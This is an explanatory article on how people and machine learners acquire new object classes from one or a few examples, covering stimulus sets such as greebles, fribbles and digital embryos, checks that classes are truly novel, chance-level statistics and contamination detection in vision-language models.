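# How well people learn entirely new object classes from one or a few examples

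## What it means to learn a new object class from one or a few examples

One-shot learning means learning a new class from a single example. People do it with objects from early childhood on, usually without noticing. Suppose a neighbour takes a forked wooden tool out of a drawer, calls it a "dax" and asks a visitor to fetch another one. Even if the visitor has never heard of a dax, they will probably come back with something forked, though it may be blue plastic and half the size. Psychologists have studied this rapid learning since the 1970s, and it also interests engineers. Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* that a child can get the idea of a giraffe from one picture in a book, while the best artificial neural networks of the time (programs that learn by adjusting large numbers of numerical weights) needed hundreds or thousands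 of pictures.

*Who is she?*, a laboratory study of how children learn categories, used eight sets of invented objects with names like "wug", "dax" and "blicket". The four objects in a set had the same shape but differed in colour and texture. Children saw three of them in training and had to find the fourth at the test. The choices also included a distractor, an object of a different shape that the child had seen during training, but not under that name. Without it, a child might have scored well just by choosing something familiar.

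### The basic terms

An object class is a set of objects that people treat as the same kind of thing, such as chairs or daxes. An exemplar is a member of the class that the learner gets as an example. Learning from one exemplar is called one-shot learning, and learning from a handful is called few-shot learning, so the children with the three wugs were few-shot learners.

The test of learning is generalisation, meaning correct responses to objects or images that were not among the examples. A visitor who fetches the same wooden dax a second time has shown only that they remember that tool.

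Experimenters often set the problem as an N-way, K-shot task, in which the learner chooses among N classes after seeing K examples of each. In a 5-way, 1-shot task, for instance, a person sees one example from each of five unfamiliar classes and decides which class a sixth object belongs to. With three examples of each class, the task becomes 5-way, 3-shot. Machine-learning researchers call the labelled examples the support set and the items to classify the query set. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) explains these terms at length.

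Chance level is the accuracy expected from guessing. In an N-way task it is 1/N, so 20% with five classes and 5% with twenty, regardless of how many examples the learner has seen. Vinyals and colleagues tested a network on handwritten characters that were not in its training data. With one example per character, it chose correctly among five characters 80.0% of the time and among twenty 69.5% of the time. A method that only compared pixels scored 41.7% and 26.7%. Both methods were less accurate with twenty characters, but the pixel method's accuracy rose from about twice chance to about five times chance.

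Comparing human studies by their headline scores is also misleading. In *One-shot generalization in humans revealed through a drawing task* (Tiedemann, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2022), 15 people sorted unfamiliar shapes into eight classes and got 86% right, where guessing would give 12.5%. In *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?* (Lee and DiCarlo, 2023), people who had seen one example scored 65% on a choice between two objects, where guessing would give 50%. The tasks differ in so many ways that the gap between 86% and 65% doesn't show which group learned better.

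A correct choice also may not show that a person has learned a class, because they may pick the object that looks most like the exemplar without forming any idea of what else could belong. Tiedemann and colleagues had people draw new members of a class for this reason. The problem is worse with infants, since researchers mostly have to rely on how long a baby looks at something. *Perception of an object's global shape is best described by a model* found that babies who had grown used to a single new object then classified others by their underlying shape. The study did not call this one-shot learning, because it is hard to tell from looking times whether a baby has learned a new class or is only judging resemblance.

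### Why one example cannot fix a class

The visitor can't work out from logic alone what counts as a dax. The tool belongs to the set of forked tools, the set of wooden things, the set of things in that drawer, and any arbitrary list that includes it. Tiedemann and colleagues point out that infinitely many sets contain a given exemplar, and any of them could be the class it came from. The philosopher W. V. Quine raised the same puzzle about words in 1960. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, give the example of a child who hears "dog" as a Dalmatian runs past. The word might mean dogs, Dalmatians, spotted things, the front half of a dog, or all dogs together with the Lone Ranger's horse.

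A learner who considered every possible grouping of objects equally likely to be a class could not generalize from examples. Suppose there are ten objects. Each is either in or out of a grouping, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 groupings, and 512 of them contain the exemplar. Exactly 256 of those 512 also contain any given second object, however similar it is to the exemplar. The learner would therefore give a near-copy of the dax and a teapot the same 50% chance of belonging to the class. More examples would not help, because after three, 128 groupings remain and 64 of them contain any given fourth object.

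So a learner must favour some groupings over others before seeing the example. This preference comes partly from prior knowledge, which here means everything a person or network brings from earlier experience, including the features it can pick out, its habits of grouping and the names it has learned. A person may also bring constraints that don't come from experience. In *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007) argue that learning from examples is impossible without constraints on the guesses a learner considers, and that some of these constraints must be innate while others are learned. Probability theory can be used to describe how a learner might weigh such constraints against the examples.

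Some of this knowledge is ordinary. *Hypothesizing an algorithm from one example* discusses a puzzle in which the learner must work out a rule for changing a word from a single example. People can do this partly because they already have the concepts "reverse" and "uppercase". The paper cites an estimate that the average adult knows between 10,000 and 42,000 words, which gives a rough idea of how many existing concepts people can use to learn a new class.

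Real learners, unlike the even-handed one in the count, favor some possible classes over others. Xu and Tenenbaum showed 22 students one example of a new word, such as a Dalmatian called a "fep", and asked them to pick the other feps from 24 photographs. Averaged over animals, vegetables and vehicles, the students chose 96% of the closest matches (such as other Dalmatians), 76% of the other members of the same everyday class (other breeds of dog) and 9% of the wider family (other animals). They almost never chose anything outside that family. When they saw three closely matched examples, such as three Dalmatians, instead of one, they chose only 16% of the other members of the everyday class, although nothing had ruled those out.

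The students' preferences are easy to explain, since all of them knew about dogs. Less familiar objects give a better idea of how widely people apply such preferences. In *Human shape perception spontaneously discovers the biological origin of novel, but natural, stimuli*, participants sorted 3D-printed models of cells from the smelling organs of tadpoles, which few people have ever seen, by hand. Different people arranged the models similarly, and the researchers could identify a cell's biological type from where people had put its model. Sorting is a different task from learning a class from an example, but the result suggests that people already have a sense of which shapes belong together and can apply it to objects they have no names for.

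### Four things that can be new

Experimenters call their objects "novel" in at least four situations: when the individual object is new, when its class is new, when the features that define the class are new, and when the task is new.

Someone who sees a particular chair for the first time is seeing a new object, but they already know the class it belongs to. Giving the chair a new name does not change this. In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) called a chair a "blomwich" and tested whether vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text, would adopt the name. The five models, which were small or are now dated, used invented names least for familiar things and most for objects that resembled nothing real. A learner that does not adopt "blomwich" may still be able to learn a new class, because its difficulty is that it already has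 a word for chairs.

A class can be new even when all its parts are familiar. The same set of images includes a cross between a boar and a toaster. Nearly everyone who sees it knows what boars and toasters are, but nobody already has a class for boar-toasters. Learning this class from one picture requires generalisation, because the learner must still decide which other hybrids would count. In a sense, though, the learner did the hard work long ago, when learning what boars and toasters are. Two English words come close to describing the hybrid, and a person can remember those words instead of the picture.

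New features are much harder to create. Tiedemann and colleagues made their shapes by hand so that none would resemble a real object, giving each a main body and up to five parts. But the parts were things like spikes and twirls, and people already know what spikes look like. Perhaps no visible object has entirely new features, since anything with an outline has edges and curves. It is therefore more sensible to ask how many of a class's distinguishing features the learner has had practice using.

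A comparison by Vinyals and colleagues gives some idea of how much that practice helps a machine. They trained a network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, after removing 118 classes at random. They then tested it on the missing classes, where it had to choose among five classes given one example of each. It scored 87.6%. When the 118 missing classes were instead all the dogs, it scored 59.8%. The test classes were absent from training in both cases, but features that tell one breed from another were much less useful to the network when it trained without dogs. Breeds also look more alike than classes drawn at random, so some of the drop must come from a harder choice, and the experiment did not measure how much.

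A learner can also be familiar with the task even when the objects are new. In the main experiment by Lee and DiCarlo, people learned to tell two unfamiliar objects apart by pressing one of two keys, then started again with another pair, for up to 64 pairs. Of the 70 participants, 22 completed them all. The objects in the last pair were still new to them, but by then they had long known how the exercise worked. Networks can also be trained on the kind of task they will be tested on. Vinyals and colleagues trained theirs on many small problems, each with a few classes and a few examples, so that training would match the test. The final test used new classes, but the network had practiced that kind of problem throughout training.

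### What an experiment can measure

How well people learn new classes can be measured in several ways, and a learner can do well on one measure and badly on another. Lee and DiCarlo's experiment covers most of these measures. On each trial, participants saw a picture of one of two computer-generated objects for about a fifth of a second, with the object's background, position, size and pose chosen at random. They answered by pressing a key and were then told whether they were right. No picture appeared twice, so every trial after the first tested generalisation.

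As mentioned above, people were 65% accurate after one example. They needed about four examples to reach 75%, and about six to reach nine-tenths of their eventual score. After 99 pictures, with feedback on each, they were 87% accurate on average. On the hardest tenth of the pairs, however, their accuracy over the whole session was only about 65%.

People's ability to recognize an object when their view of it changes is a separate limit on learning from few examples, and measuring it requires controlling what they have seen. In another experiment, people saw one picture of each object before the test. They performed almost perfectly when the object appeared in a different place or against a different background, but did worse as it changed in size or rotated in depth.

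The number of classes a person can learn is harder to measure. The N of an N-way task counts only the options offered at one time, and someone could work through 64 two-way problems while forgetting each pair as the next arrived. Testing many classes is also difficult because an object stops being new once a participant has seen it. Morgenstern, Schmidt and Fleming (2019), in *One-shot categorization of novel object classes in humans*, avoided this problem by recruiting 500 people online to judge objects from 20 new classes. That design shows how well people in general handle 20 classes, but not how many any one person could remember.

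Finally, retention is what people still remember after a delay. Many experiments never test it, and if the exemplars stay in view during the test, participants hardly need even short-term memory. The best-known early figure comes from a 1978 study by Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett, which Xu and Tenenbaum describe. Children heard an adult ask for "the chromium tray, not the blue one", and many worked out that "chromium" meant the olive-green colour of the other tray. About half still remembered the link some five weeks later. Psychologists call a quick first guess at a word's meaning fast mapping. But "chromium" named a colour, so the study provides little evidence about how long people remember a new class of objects.

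### Three kinds of machine learner

Researchers compare people with machines that learn in different ways, and these differences affect what a comparison can show. The simplest method adds a new classifier to a pretrained network, one that has already learned from a large set of images. The network turns each picture into a representation, a long list of numbers (2,048 in one of the models that Lee and DiCarlo tested). The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest total. Feedback changes the classifier's weights but not the network, so whatever the network contributes was there before the first example.

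Another approach, called fine-tuning, retrains the network itself on the new examples. This is risky with one picture per class, because a network with many adjustable weights can fit that picture exactly without learning anything that applies to other pictures. Vinyals and colleagues saw severe overfitting of this kind, though the retraining sometimes helped a little. It raised one network's five-way, one-shot score from 80.0% to 82.3% on the handwritten characters, but on a set of small colour photographs the score fell from 36.6% to 36.2%. Much of the research that *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* covers tries to make such retraining more effective by first training networks on many small tasks, so that a few weight changes will then produce a large improvement.

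A vision-language model can learn in a third way, called in-context learning, which uses examples in its prompt and doesn't change its weights. Tür and colleagues gave their models a picture of an object with its invented name, four similar-looking pictures with other captions, and then an altered version of the object with a blank where the name should go.

In all these machines, most of the prior knowledge is spread through the weights, where nobody can read it directly. Peters, DiCarlo and colleagues (2024), in *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?*, contrast this with an explicit model of how things in the world produce images, and leave open how much human vision relies on either. The machines also differ in how long they keep a new class. A new classifier or a retrained network can keep it as long as its weights are saved. A model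 that has learned "blomwich" from a prompt loses the word when the prompt is gone, unless someone supplies the example again.

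## Making objects that people have not seen before

To measure how quickly people learn a new class, an experimenter needs a class they don't know, and no method of making one meets every requirement at once. If the objects look too much like familiar things, participants will use what they know about dogs or chairs, but results from objects that look too strange may not apply to ordinary ones. The members of the class also have to differ from one another, preferably by an amount the experimenter can control.

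### Objects designed by hand

Greebles, small figures with a body and several protrusions, are probably the best-known invented objects in vision research. Gauthier and Tarr (1997), in *Becoming a “Greeble” Expert*, used them to study whether people recognise faces with mechanisms specific to faces or with general skills they have developed through practice on many similar-looking examples. They needed objects that closely resembled one another but that nobody had practised recognising.

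The 60 greebles in the set divide into two "genders" and five families. Gender depends on whether a greeble's protrusions point up or down, and family depends on the shape of its body. Each family has six individuals of each gender, with different combinations of parts. An experimenter can therefore set an easy task or a hard one with the same objects. *Is increased activation in the fusiform face area to Greebles a result* (2023) reports on 16 students who trained on greebles for about two weeks. After one session they were about 90% accurate on gender, while their accuracy on individuals was still improving. The gender score is weak evidence about how people learn complex shapes, because the students only had to notice which way the protrusions pointed.

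Greebles also look a little like faces. Brants and colleagues (2011), in *Activation of Fusiform Face Area by Greebles Is Related to Face Similarity*, scanned the fusiform face area, a part of the brain that responds strongly to faces, in eight people before and after ten hours of greeble training. Even before training, this area responded differently to upright and upside-down greebles, which the researchers took as a sign that people were treating greebles as faces. Interviews with the participants afterwards supported this.

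The 2023 study disputes that interpretation. It used lopsided greebles to make them less face-like, and found no reliable difference between upright and upside-down ones. But it mostly failed to find the difference for real faces too, so the test may be poor at detecting face-likeness. In one of its two training groups, the face area responded more to greebles than to other objects before any training, and the paper accepts that people sometimes find greebles face-like from the start. Each group had eight people, which is too few to settle how much training matters. Whatever the effect of training, the resemblance to faces is a problem for research on few-shot learning, because someone who learns greebles quickly may be using a lifetime of practice with faces.

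Fribbles have a different design, which makes it easier to measure how much two objects differ. *Meet the Fribbles* (Barry, Griffith and colleagues, 2014) describes 12 "species" of these colourful, animal-like objects. Each fribble has a central body with a head, legs and two tail parts. Each of these four parts comes in three forms, so a species has 3⁴ = 81 members. For any one member, 8 of the other 80 differ from it in one part, 24 in two, 32 in three and 16 in all four.

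Counting parts is a poor measure of how different two fribbles look. Barry and colleagues asked people to rate, on a scale from 1 to 20, how similar the members of two species were to a standard fribble. Ratings were higher when more parts matched, but the head affected them more than any other part. A fribble with a new head therefore looks less like the standard than one with new legs, even though each differs from it by one part. Perhaps people saw the fribbles as animals and paid attention to their heads, or perhaps the heads were just more noticeable.

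Fribble classes can also be too easy to tell apart. *Exploration of complex visual feature spaces for object perception* explains that a class of fribbles has a fixed body form and four fixed places where the other parts attach, so a learner can spot what all 81 members share from a single example. If two classes have different bodies, a person can sort them perfectly by body alone, without looking at the heads or tails. When this happens, accuracy is usually near-perfect after one example, and the experimenter can confirm the cause by hiding the body and checking whether accuracy drops sharply.

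### Photographs of odd real objects

Experimenters can photograph real things that few people recognise instead of designing new objects. *The Novel Object and Unusual Name (NOUN) Database* (Horst and Hout, 2015) contains 64 such photographs, collected mainly for research on how children learn words. Real objects have natural shading, texture and colour, so they don't stand out next to a picture of a cup or a shoe. If the new object were a drawn shape, a child might guess that it is the "dax" just because it looks artificial.

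Horst and Hout showed the photographs to 32 students and asked whether they had seen each object before, what they would call it and what they thought it really was. On average, 69% said they had not seen a given object. But the figure ranged from 97% for the least familiar object to 19% for the most familiar, so an experimenter who picks photographs at random may choose an object that most people have seen before.

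A subtler problem is that people may already have a word that fits an unfamiliar object well enough, such as "box" or "maraca", and can use the word in place of the picture, as with the boar-toaster. On average, 47% of the students who named an object agreed on the name, even though Horst and Hout ignored descriptions like "orange" and treated synonyms as the same answer. Four objects passed 85% agreement, a threshold from earlier research for treating an object as nameable. For one of the four, the researchers had counted any word for a vehicle or a flying object as agreement. Many students thought another photograph looked like a dog toy.

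These objects were also made for a purpose, and the University of Sussex's *NOUN Database* page offers a list of what they are. They are new only to people who have not come across them, so their familiarity may differ between countries or age groups. An object that the students rated as unfamiliar could still be familiar to a toddler in another country, or could appear in the training data of a network trained on billions of web pictures.

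Horst and Hout also measured which objects look alike. The students dragged pictures around a screen, putting similar ones close together, until every one of the 2,016 possible pairs had appeared together at least once. Their arrangements took about four dimensions to describe well, so they were not judging by colour and shape alone. An experimenter can use the results to choose a wrong answer that looks very similar to the right one or very different.

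Whole classes are harder to get this way, because an odd object usually comes without a varied set of similar objects. For ten of the objects, Horst and Hout tested sets of three exemplars that differed only in colour. The students placed members of the same set much closer together than objects from different sets, at an average distance of 0.11 against 0.93 (the units are arbitrary). Someone who learns such a class from one example has learned to recognise the same shape in another colour. That is a reasonable task for a small child, but it is much easier than recognising an armchair after seeing a stool. The task also assumes that class membership depends on shape and not colour.

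### Digital embryos

A computer program that imitates growth and inheritance can produce object classes with more natural variety. The vision researchers Mark Brady and Daniel Kersten used such objects, called digital embryos, in a 2003 study of how people learn new objects. Other researchers later added a way to breed them into families.

The process starts with an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces, and the program treats each face as a cell. The program places imaginary sources of growth signals on the surface, at random positions and with random strengths. These act like the chemical signals that guide growth in a real embryo. Over repeated cycles, cells near the sources divide, swell, move or die, and the solid develops lobes and hollows. No two runs produce the same shape because the random settings change each time. More cell divisions generally give a more complicated object.

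To make a class, the experimenter chooses a finished embryo as a parent and runs the growth process again from its shape, with small random changes for each offspring. All the offspring of one parent form a class. The experimenter can also breed from the offspring to make classes within classes. If the program doesn't let cells divide during breeding, every corner of one embryo corresponds to a corner of its siblings, so the experimenter can average two siblings or make a smooth series of shapes between them.

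In *Comparing Supervised Learning Dynamics*, Huber, Mast and Wichmann (2024) made three classes in this way, called Lauz, Puns and Eulf. They grew three parents from an icosahedron and bred 100 offspring from each. They then took pictures of every object at 30-degree steps around two axes. Each axis has 12 positions, and the two share the starting position, so each object had 23 pictures and the whole set had 6,900.

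Huber and colleagues wanted classes with what Wittgenstein called family resemblance. Members of such a class overlap in many ways, but no single feature belongs to all of them and to no outsiders. Breeding tends to produce this because the random changes can affect any part of the shape. One offspring may lose the parent's left lobe while its sibling keeps the lobe and loses a hollow. No rule such as "a Lauz has two lobes" was used to define the class, so participants have no such rule to discover.

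A feature can help people identify an object's class without settling the question. Suppose a bulge appears on five out of six members of one class and two out of six members of another. If both classes are equally common, a person who sees the bulge and guesses the first class will be right 5/(5 + 2), or about 71%, of the time. To do better, they have to combine the bulge with other clues, whereas the body alone can be enough to identify a fribble's class.

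Even with inheritance, people may not see the families. In a pretest, Huber and colleagues found that their three classes were too alike and that participants struggled to learn them. They therefore kept only the half of each class whose objects were most similar to one another, which left 3,450 pictures. They chose these objects with a standard formula that scores how alike two pictures are, using pictures of each object in its starting position.

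This made the classes easier to tell apart, but it also made them tighter than the families that breeding had produced. The formula compared objects from only one side, so two embryos that matched from the front could still differ at the back. Learning remained difficult. One of the 12 participants scored above chance from the start, and only seven of the other 11 met the researchers' strict criterion for improvement. When scores stay near chance, an experimenter can't immediately tell whether people are slow learners or the classes hardly differ. A pretest helps, and so does checking whether a simple computer classifier can separate the classes.

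The main advantage of digital embryos is control over what people see. Each one is a complete 3D model, so the experimenter can change its size, lighting, surface or background without changing its shape, or print it as a solid object for people to handle. Lee and DiCarlo's 3D models offer similar control, but each of their "classes" was a single rigid object. More recently, *Synthetic Scene Generation for Evaluating Visual Feature Contributions to Segmentation Decisions* described software that uses digital embryos to produce cluttered scenes where objects partly hide one another.

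The objects have a recognisable style because the existing programs mostly make smooth, rounded forms, with few of the flat sides and sharp edges common in tools and furniture. Some participants may see sea creatures in them. Results from embryos may therefore apply better to living things than to manufactured objects.

### Twenty classes made from shape skeletons

Morgenstern and colleagues tested 500 people on 20 classes of flat outlines. In an earlier version of the study, *Determining visual shape features for novel object classes* (2017), Morgenstern, Schmidt and Fleming made each base shape by joining pieces of outline from different natural-looking shapes. The whole shape was unfamiliar, though a piece that came from an animal might still remind someone of a leg.

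They then produced new members of each class by changing the base shape's skeleton. A skeleton is a set of branching lines that run through the middle of a shape, a bit like a stick figure, with a branch for each limb. The researchers varied the position, length, width and orientation of the limbs and generated a new outline from the altered skeleton. A new member might have a limb that is longer and thinner than the base shape's and points in a slightly different direction.

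Because numbers describe each skeleton, the researchers could calculate the distance between two shapes. For shapes with numbers a₁, a₂, … and b₁, b₂, …, the distance is √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + …]. The researchers sorted test shapes into 25 equal steps of distance from the base shape, from very close to far away. The examples that people saw all came from near the base shape.

*A dataset for evaluating one-shot categorization of novel object classes* (Morgenstern, Schmidt and Fleming, 2020) includes the shapes, the computer code and every response. Each display showed a test shape with either 1 or 16 examples around it. There were ten displays for each combination of class (20), distance (25) and number of examples (2), or 10,000 in total. The 500 participants each judged 20 displays, one from every class, so each display was judged once.

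The dataset records the test shape's distance from the examples and whether each person accepted it as a member of the class. Researchers can use these records to study where people draw the boundary of a class, a question that may have no correct answer. They can also run a network on the same displays and compare its answers with people's.

Equal distances between the shapes' skeletons may not look equal to a person, just as a new head and new legs are not equal changes to a fribble. The researchers also didn't vary complexity and variety separately. They classed shapes with six or more limbs as highly variable and shapes with five or fewer as less variable, because extra limbs made the members of a class look less alike. If people treat the two groups differently, the reason could be the number of limbs rather than the variety within a class.

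### The designer's habits

Making classes from a formula has a more general problem. *Human shape perception spontaneously discovers the biological origin of novel, but natural* points out that experimenters who write the generating process have already assumed which features make up a class. Morgenstern and colleagues made classes by moving limbs, and in the 2017 version of their study, models with information about how the limbs varied best matched people's judgements. This result is informative because people could have missed that variation, but it can't show that they would rely on limbs if the classes differed in some other way.

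The tadpole cells mentioned earlier were meant to avoid this, since no experimenter had decided their shapes. The researchers used 30 cells, six from each of five groups. One group was for cells they could not confidently assign to a type.

The average correlation between two people's arrangements of the models was 0.66, where 1 would mean that the distances between objects followed exactly the same pattern. The correlation with the cells' biological types was only 0.29. People's arrangements depended most on size and spikiness, which are useful clues to a cell's type but aren't enough to determine it. With natural objects, the experimenter doesn't have to invent a class, but people may group the objects differently from the official classification. The supply of natural objects is also limited, and the experimenter can't produce a slightly spikier cell on demand.

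### Pictures from image-generating models

In 2026, an experimenter can also describe an object in words and get a picture of it from an image-generating model, a network trained on a large collection of images. This takes seconds and needs no skill in 3D design. The pictures can have realistic materials and lighting, and hybrids such as the boar-toaster are easy to request.

That convenience is also a weakness, since participants can probably put such an object into words as well. Asking for "an object that resembles nothing" doesn't necessarily help, because the model's output depends on the pictures it was trained on and may repeatedly include familiar materials, handles, eyes or symmetrical bodies. The model might also give one class a particular background or colour scheme unrelated to the object, and a participant could learn that instead.

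Models that only produce flat images also give the experimenter less control over variety than digital embryos do. Two views of a digital embryo always show the same object because both come from one 3D model. An image generator may change the object's shape when generating a second view, and it provides no measured distance between members of a class. When people are compared with machines, the new objects may also be more familiar to the network under test than to people if the network learned from the same sort of pictures as the generator.

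Some of these faults are easy to look for. Several people can name each picture independently, as Horst and Hout's students did, and strong agreement would mean that the object is not very new. The experimenter can also cut the object out and see whether a classifier still identifies the class from the background. A style shared by every picture is harder to detect, because the set contains nothing to compare it with. Using a second generator, or adding some digital embryos, would give a rough idea of how much the results depend on that style.

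The table compares what each method makes new and where it is most likely to mislead.

| Method | What is new | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Greebles | The individuals and their families | They look somewhat like faces, and one feature gives away the gender |
| Fribbles | The combinations of body and parts | The body alone can identify the class, and people see animals |
| NOUN photographs | The object, for most people who see it | Some participants know the object or have a name that fits it |
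| Digital embryos | The 3D shapes and the families | Families can be too alike to learn, and most shapes are smooth and rounded |
| Skeleton-based outlines | The whole shape and its range of variation | The researchers decide in advance that limbs define the class |
| Printed tadpole cells | Natural shapes that few people have seen | Biological types may not match the groups that people see |
| Image-generating models | The picture, and sometimes the combination of parts | Familiar features and a shared style may come from the generator |

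## Checking that a class is new to the person or the machine

An object can look strange to the experimenter who made it and still be familiar to some of the people in the experiment. They may have seen it before, have a word that fits it, or be able to pick out the other members of its class without any example. An experimenter can check for this by asking people about the objects, testing people before teaching them anything, and testing a separate group who never see an example. Experimenters have to check networks in other ways, because networks can't answer questions about the objects and their training data may include almost anything on the web.

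### Asking people what they know

The easiest check is a questionnaire. Researchers studying beetles can use it to exclude beetle collectors, and those studying greebles can exclude anyone who was trained to tell greebles apart in another laboratory's experiment. Such earlier training is most likely when the set of objects is well known or when the participants are online volunteers who take part in many experiments.

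A separate group of people similar to the participants should rate the objects, because rating an object requires looking at it closely. The questions Horst and Hout asked about the familiarity and names of the objects in their photographs are a good model. Questions about names can't replace questions about familiarity, because a person may have owned a gadget for years without knowing its name.

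Even when few people know each object, many participants may know at least one. Suppose 10% of people know any given object, and knowing one makes a person no more likely to know another. Then 41% of participants will know at least one object in an experiment with five (1 − 0.9⁵), and 88% will in an experiment with 20. It is therefore worth asking participants again at the end which objects they already knew, and leaving out their answers for those. By then, though, some may confuse objects they knew beforehand with ones they first saw in the experiment.

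Familiarity ratings are also a poor measure of whether someone already knows the features of a new class. Someone who truthfully says they have never seen a digital embryo may have years of practice telling apart other rounded, lumpy things, such as potatoes.

### Does accuracy start at chance?

People who already know the classes should do better than guessing before anyone teaches them, so a few trials at the start can test whether the classes are new to them. Huber and colleagues, who taught three classes, looked at each person's accuracy over 12 trials.

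With three classes, a guesser has a 1/3 chance of being right on each trial and averages four correct answers in 12 trials. The probability of exactly k correct answers is C(12, k) × (1/3)ᵏ × (2/3)¹²⁻ᵏ, where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose which k trials are correct. Adding this up from k = 8 to k = 12 gives a probability of about 0.019 for eight or more correct answers. The probability of seven or more is 0.066, above the usual 5% limit, so a person must get at least eight right before the experimenter can say they did better than chance.

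Many people who know something about the classes will not reach eight. Someone whose true accuracy is 50%, compared with 33% for guessing, will get eight or more right only about 19% of the time. This rises to 44% at a true accuracy of 60%, and to 72% at 70%. Passing the test by not scoring above chance is therefore weak evidence that the classes are new.

The test can also flag people who are only guessing. If 12 people guess, there is about a 20% chance that at least one gets eight or more right, so the one participant whom Huber and colleagues excluded for starting above chance may have been lucky.

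Reporting the range of true accuracies that fit a score is more informative. For someone who gets four out of 12, the score expected from guessing among three options, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 65%. Larger samples narrow it. *Implicit Learning of Recursive Context-Free Grammars*, a study of how people pick up the rules of an artificial language, asked 80 trained participants which two of three words belonged to the same class. They averaged 31%, compared with 33% for guessing. The confidence interval for their average also reached only 33%, so whatever they had learned as a group could have helped them very little with this question.

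Giving each person more trials also gives them more chances to learn the classes during the test, especially if they hear whether each answer was right. An experimenter would need roughly 50 trials per person to have an 80% chance of detecting someone whose true accuracy is 50%, and people can learn a lot in that many trials. Pooling answers across people keeps each person's test short. Twelve people with 12 trials each give 144 answers, and about 58 correct would be enough to show that the group did better than chance. If everyone's true accuracy were 50%, the group would almost certainly get at least that many right. However, the pooled test can't identify which people knew the classes, and it could miss one expert among 11 people who were guessing.

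A more basic problem is that the test requires people to name the classes. Imagine someone who can see which objects are Lauz, which are Puns and which are Eulf, but has never heard the three words. If they give each group one of the names at random, there are six possible assignments. One is correct for all three classes, three are correct for one class and two are correct for none. With equal numbers of trials from each class and no feedback, this person scores above chance only one time in six, and otherwise looks like a novice despite already being able to separate the classes perfectly.

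### A group that sees no examples

An experimenter can check whether people already see the classes by asking a separate group to sort the test objects without showing them any examples. This control became well known through research on amnesia. E.P., a man with profound amnesia, could sort dot patterns into members and non-members of a class about as well as other people, although he could not recognise patterns he had seen. Some psychologists took this as evidence that the brain learns classes with a different memory system from the one it uses to remember individual things.

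Palmeri and Flanery (1999), in *Investigating the Relationship Between Perceptual Categorization and Recognition Memory*, suspected that the sorting test might not require memory of the examples. They told volunteers that dot patterns had flashed up during an earlier task, too briefly to notice, although no patterns had been shown. The volunteers then took the same kind of test as the patients.

*How experimental trial context affects perceptual categorization* (Palmeri and Mack, 2015) describes the original sorting experiment, in which people studied 40 distorted versions of one dot pattern. The test then showed them the undistorted pattern four times, along with 20 slightly distorted versions, 20 heavily distorted ones and 40 unrelated random patterns. Nobody told them whether their answers were right. Volunteers who had studied nothing sorted the patterns better than chance, and did as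 well as people who had studied examples.

People who had studied nothing could still identify members of the class because about half the test patterns resembled one another and the rest resembled nothing in particular. After a few trials, they could say "yes" to anything that looked like the patterns they kept seeing. In the recognition test, the old and new patterns were all random, with nothing to show which was which, and people who had studied nothing scored at chance.

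When a group that has seen no examples does as well as a group that has, the test measures how visibly the members of the class resemble one another. The people who saw examples may still have learned from them, but the test can't show it. The evidence for learning is the difference between the groups' scores on the same test objects. *An ERP Analysis of Recognition and Categorization Decisions in a Prototype-Distortion Task*, which recorded electrical activity in the brain, was designed to make this comparison. Some of its 63 participants had seen dot patterns during what they thought was an attention experiment, others had not, and both groups took the same test.

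Experimenters can also design the test so that people learn less about the class from the test itself. If each person judges only one object from each class, as in the experiment by Morgenstern and colleagues, they have little chance to notice which shapes recur. Experimenters can also use non-members that form a class of their own. A person with no examples may then see two groups but won't know which is the dax. Half of these people would get every object right and the other half would get every object wrong. The group's average would be 50%, which looks like guessing, so the experimenter has to check individual scores too.

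When people sort objects into unnamed piles, the experimenter has to decide which pile corresponds to which class, and this changes the chance level. Suppose someone sorts ten objects from two classes by tossing a coin for each. The average score is 50% if the experimenter names the piles in advance, but about 62% if the experimenter sees the result and then chooses the names that give the higher score.

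Even people who do see examples may keep no lasting memory of the class. Palmeri and Mack describe ten objects arranged by size, with the five smallest in class A and the five largest in class B. Someone who has just been told that object 10 is a B, and then sees the much smaller object 3, can correctly answer "A" by comparing the two. In simulations of 14 learning problems, this strategy beat chance on some, all of which were problems where an earlier study had found evidence that people formed a prototype, or average, of each class. The simulated learner had no prototype and remembered only the previous trial. An experimenter can make this strategy harder to use by putting unrelated trials between the objects or testing one object after a delay.

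Researchers can give networks a version of the same test. In *Are Few-Shot Learning Benchmarks too Simple?*, Huang, Larochelle and Lacoste-Julien (2019) gave a network 25 unlabeled pictures, five from each of five new classes. The network had to sort these pictures into five equal groups and then put each test picture into the nearest group. The researchers used the true labels only to match the groups to the classes.

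On handwritten characters, the network trained without labels was 99.1% accurate with five classes and 98.1% with twenty. A similar network trained with labels scored 99.7% and 98.9%, so the labels added less than one point. The characters were new to the network, but it had trained on many others and learned which differences in handwriting matter. On small photographs with five classes, accuracy was 69.9% without labels and 80.5% with them. Guessing would have given 20%, so most of the gain over guessing did not depend on being told which class any example belonged to.

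This is a weaker control than the one for people, because the network was still given the example pictures and the number of classes. It does suggest how to design a better task. Huang and colleagues give the example of figures that differ in shape, colour and border. Without labels, no one can tell which of these defines the class, so the labelled examples become necessary.

### What a network may have seen

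If a network's training pictures are public, researchers can search them for copies of the test pictures, including cropped or resized ones, and search the captions for the class name. Developers of commercial models often keep their training data secret. Even a complete search would mostly find copies and near-copies, and could easily miss a different photograph of the same beetle species.

Some methods look for signs of overlap in a model's answers instead. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested several such methods by deliberately training two vision-language models, both now old, on questions from standard test sets. They then used an image generator to change each picture so that a different answer became correct, for example by changing the number on a speed-limit sign. A model that had memorised the original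 answer would tend to get the altered question wrong.

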